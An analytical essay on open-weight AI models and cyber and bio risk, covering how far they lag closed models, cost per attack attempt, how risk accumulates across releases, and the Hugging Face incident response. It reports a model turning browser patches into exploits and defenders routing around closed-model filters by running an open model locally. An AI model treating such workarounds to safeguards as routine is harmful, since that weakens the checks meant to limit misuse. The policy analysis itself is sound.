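Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated network attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

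The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The institute also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. This broader measure therefore does not show the narrowing that AISI saw in cyber skills. An estimate of a single model's lag is very uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released the same week. Some of the error probably affects all the models alike, however.

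The lag gives defenders enough warning only if they can finish their work within it. Suppose they need one month to test a new closed model, two to write fixes and three to get users to install them. Those six months of work would fit within a seven-month lag but not a four-month one. Defenders also can't start until they get access to the model, which may be long after the developer has finished it.

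In July AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump in ability seen in Mythos Preview. On one benchmark in September, the open model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier.

Defenders sometimes have no such window. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Users cannot install an update before it is released, so only the browser's developer can close the gap, by shipping updates sooner or publishing the fixes later. To estimate the marginal risk, officials would also need to know what the same work costs with a closed model or a human expert.

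A release can add risk by being cheaper to use, even if it is no more capable than existing models. Comparing scores alone would miss this. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's older Opus 4.5. At those prices, an attacker with $1,000 could afford about 3,600 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 80 with Opus 4.5.

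NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended in 2024 that the government monitor leading closed models for early warning of what open models would be able to do months or years later. In cyber skills, open models are now only months behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of the best systems within a year or less. If that continues, cloud companies' control over very large models like Kimi K3 will protect against any particular ability for only about a year.

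### Whether small steps accumulate

Judging each release only against the one before could allow small increases in risk to add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed very little.

The arithmetic applies only to ten successive improvements. If ten companies publish equally capable models in the same month, an attacker needs only one of them, and total risk may rise by little more than 5%. Even with ten successive improvements, total risk rises by only about 8% if defenders reduce it by 4% after each release.

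Comparing each release with its predecessor is also the right way to judge what blocking that release would achieve, but it is a mistake to treat a small increase as zero. Suppose the risk starts at 100 units and each of ten releases raises it by 5%, adding about 63 units in total. An official who approves any increase below 10% as insignificant would approve all ten releases without counting any of the added risk. The official would count all of it by instead weighing each increase against that model's benefits.

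This reply works only if somebody can measure a 5% step. If 30% of people succeed at a task with the old model, a trial would need about 15,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative rise, to 31.5%. It would need only about 100 in each group to detect a 63% relative rise, to about 49%. The laboratory trial could not have reliably detected either rise on its main measure, because hardly anyone succeeded. Ten trials that each found no significant difference would therefore be compatible with a large total increase.

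Regulators can address this by making a second comparison against a fixed point, such as the open models available in January 2025, and repeating it every year. The larger difference is easier to measure and is relevant to a different decision. A government deciding whether to block Kimi K3 can prevent only the risk Kimi K3 adds, whereas a government writing a rule for all future open models could affect the whole sequence of releases. Advocates therefore overstate the benefit of blocking one model if they cite the 63%, and understate the possible benefit of a general rule if they cite the 5%.

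The fixed comparison could also lead officials to blame open weights for changes in risk that have other causes, such as better closed models or new kinds of software. To avoid this, they would need to estimate what the risk would have been if no developer had published any of the ten open models.

### Whether openness helps defenders

Nvidia and its co-signatories argue that open weights let many people examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. A related claim is that defenders need open models to protect other systems. Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion is a good test of this claim because the defenders tried both open and closed models.

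Hugging Face tried to reconstruct the attacker's actions using a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

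Hugging Face hosts open models, so it had a commercial reason to praise one. Its embarrassing admission that intruders had got in does not make that praise more credible, because the praise itself was not embarrassing. OpenAI's confirmation that Hugging Face used its own open-source models in the response is better evidence, since OpenAI mainly sells closed models. Hugging Face did not say which model first detected the intrusion, so only the analysis can be credited to openness.

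The benefit of a release, like its risk, should be compared with what is possible without it. Hugging Face got the help it needed from GLM-5.2, which was already public. The episode therefore supports having some capable open model available, but it provides little evidence about whether defenders also needed Kimi K3. Closed developers could have given the same help by approving incident responders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

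The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a claim by Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Which of them is right depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose attackers know of 10 flaws in a piece of software, and a new model reveals 100, including those 10, to both sides. If defenders fix 95 before anyone exploits them, attackers are left with 5 and the model has made the software safer. If defenders fix only 60, attackers have 40. A browser maker may be in the first position, and a hospital is more likely to be in the second.

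Amodei's argument that biology favours attackers depends partly on how much a model would help them. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most, but it did not test skilled biologists or later models. His other claim, that defences such as vaccines take years, is harder to dispute.

But better screening of DNA orders, which Greenblatt discusses, is another defence besides vaccines, and it could be in place before the next model appears. Screening would be less effective against people able to develop new weapons, so Amodei's point still holds for them.

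Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence against his view. Its staff saved days by analysing a log faster, but people developing a vaccine also have to wait for trials and manufacturing. Better evidence would be a case in which an open model shortened vaccine development by months and a closed model, with its filters adjusted for approved researchers, could not have done the same.
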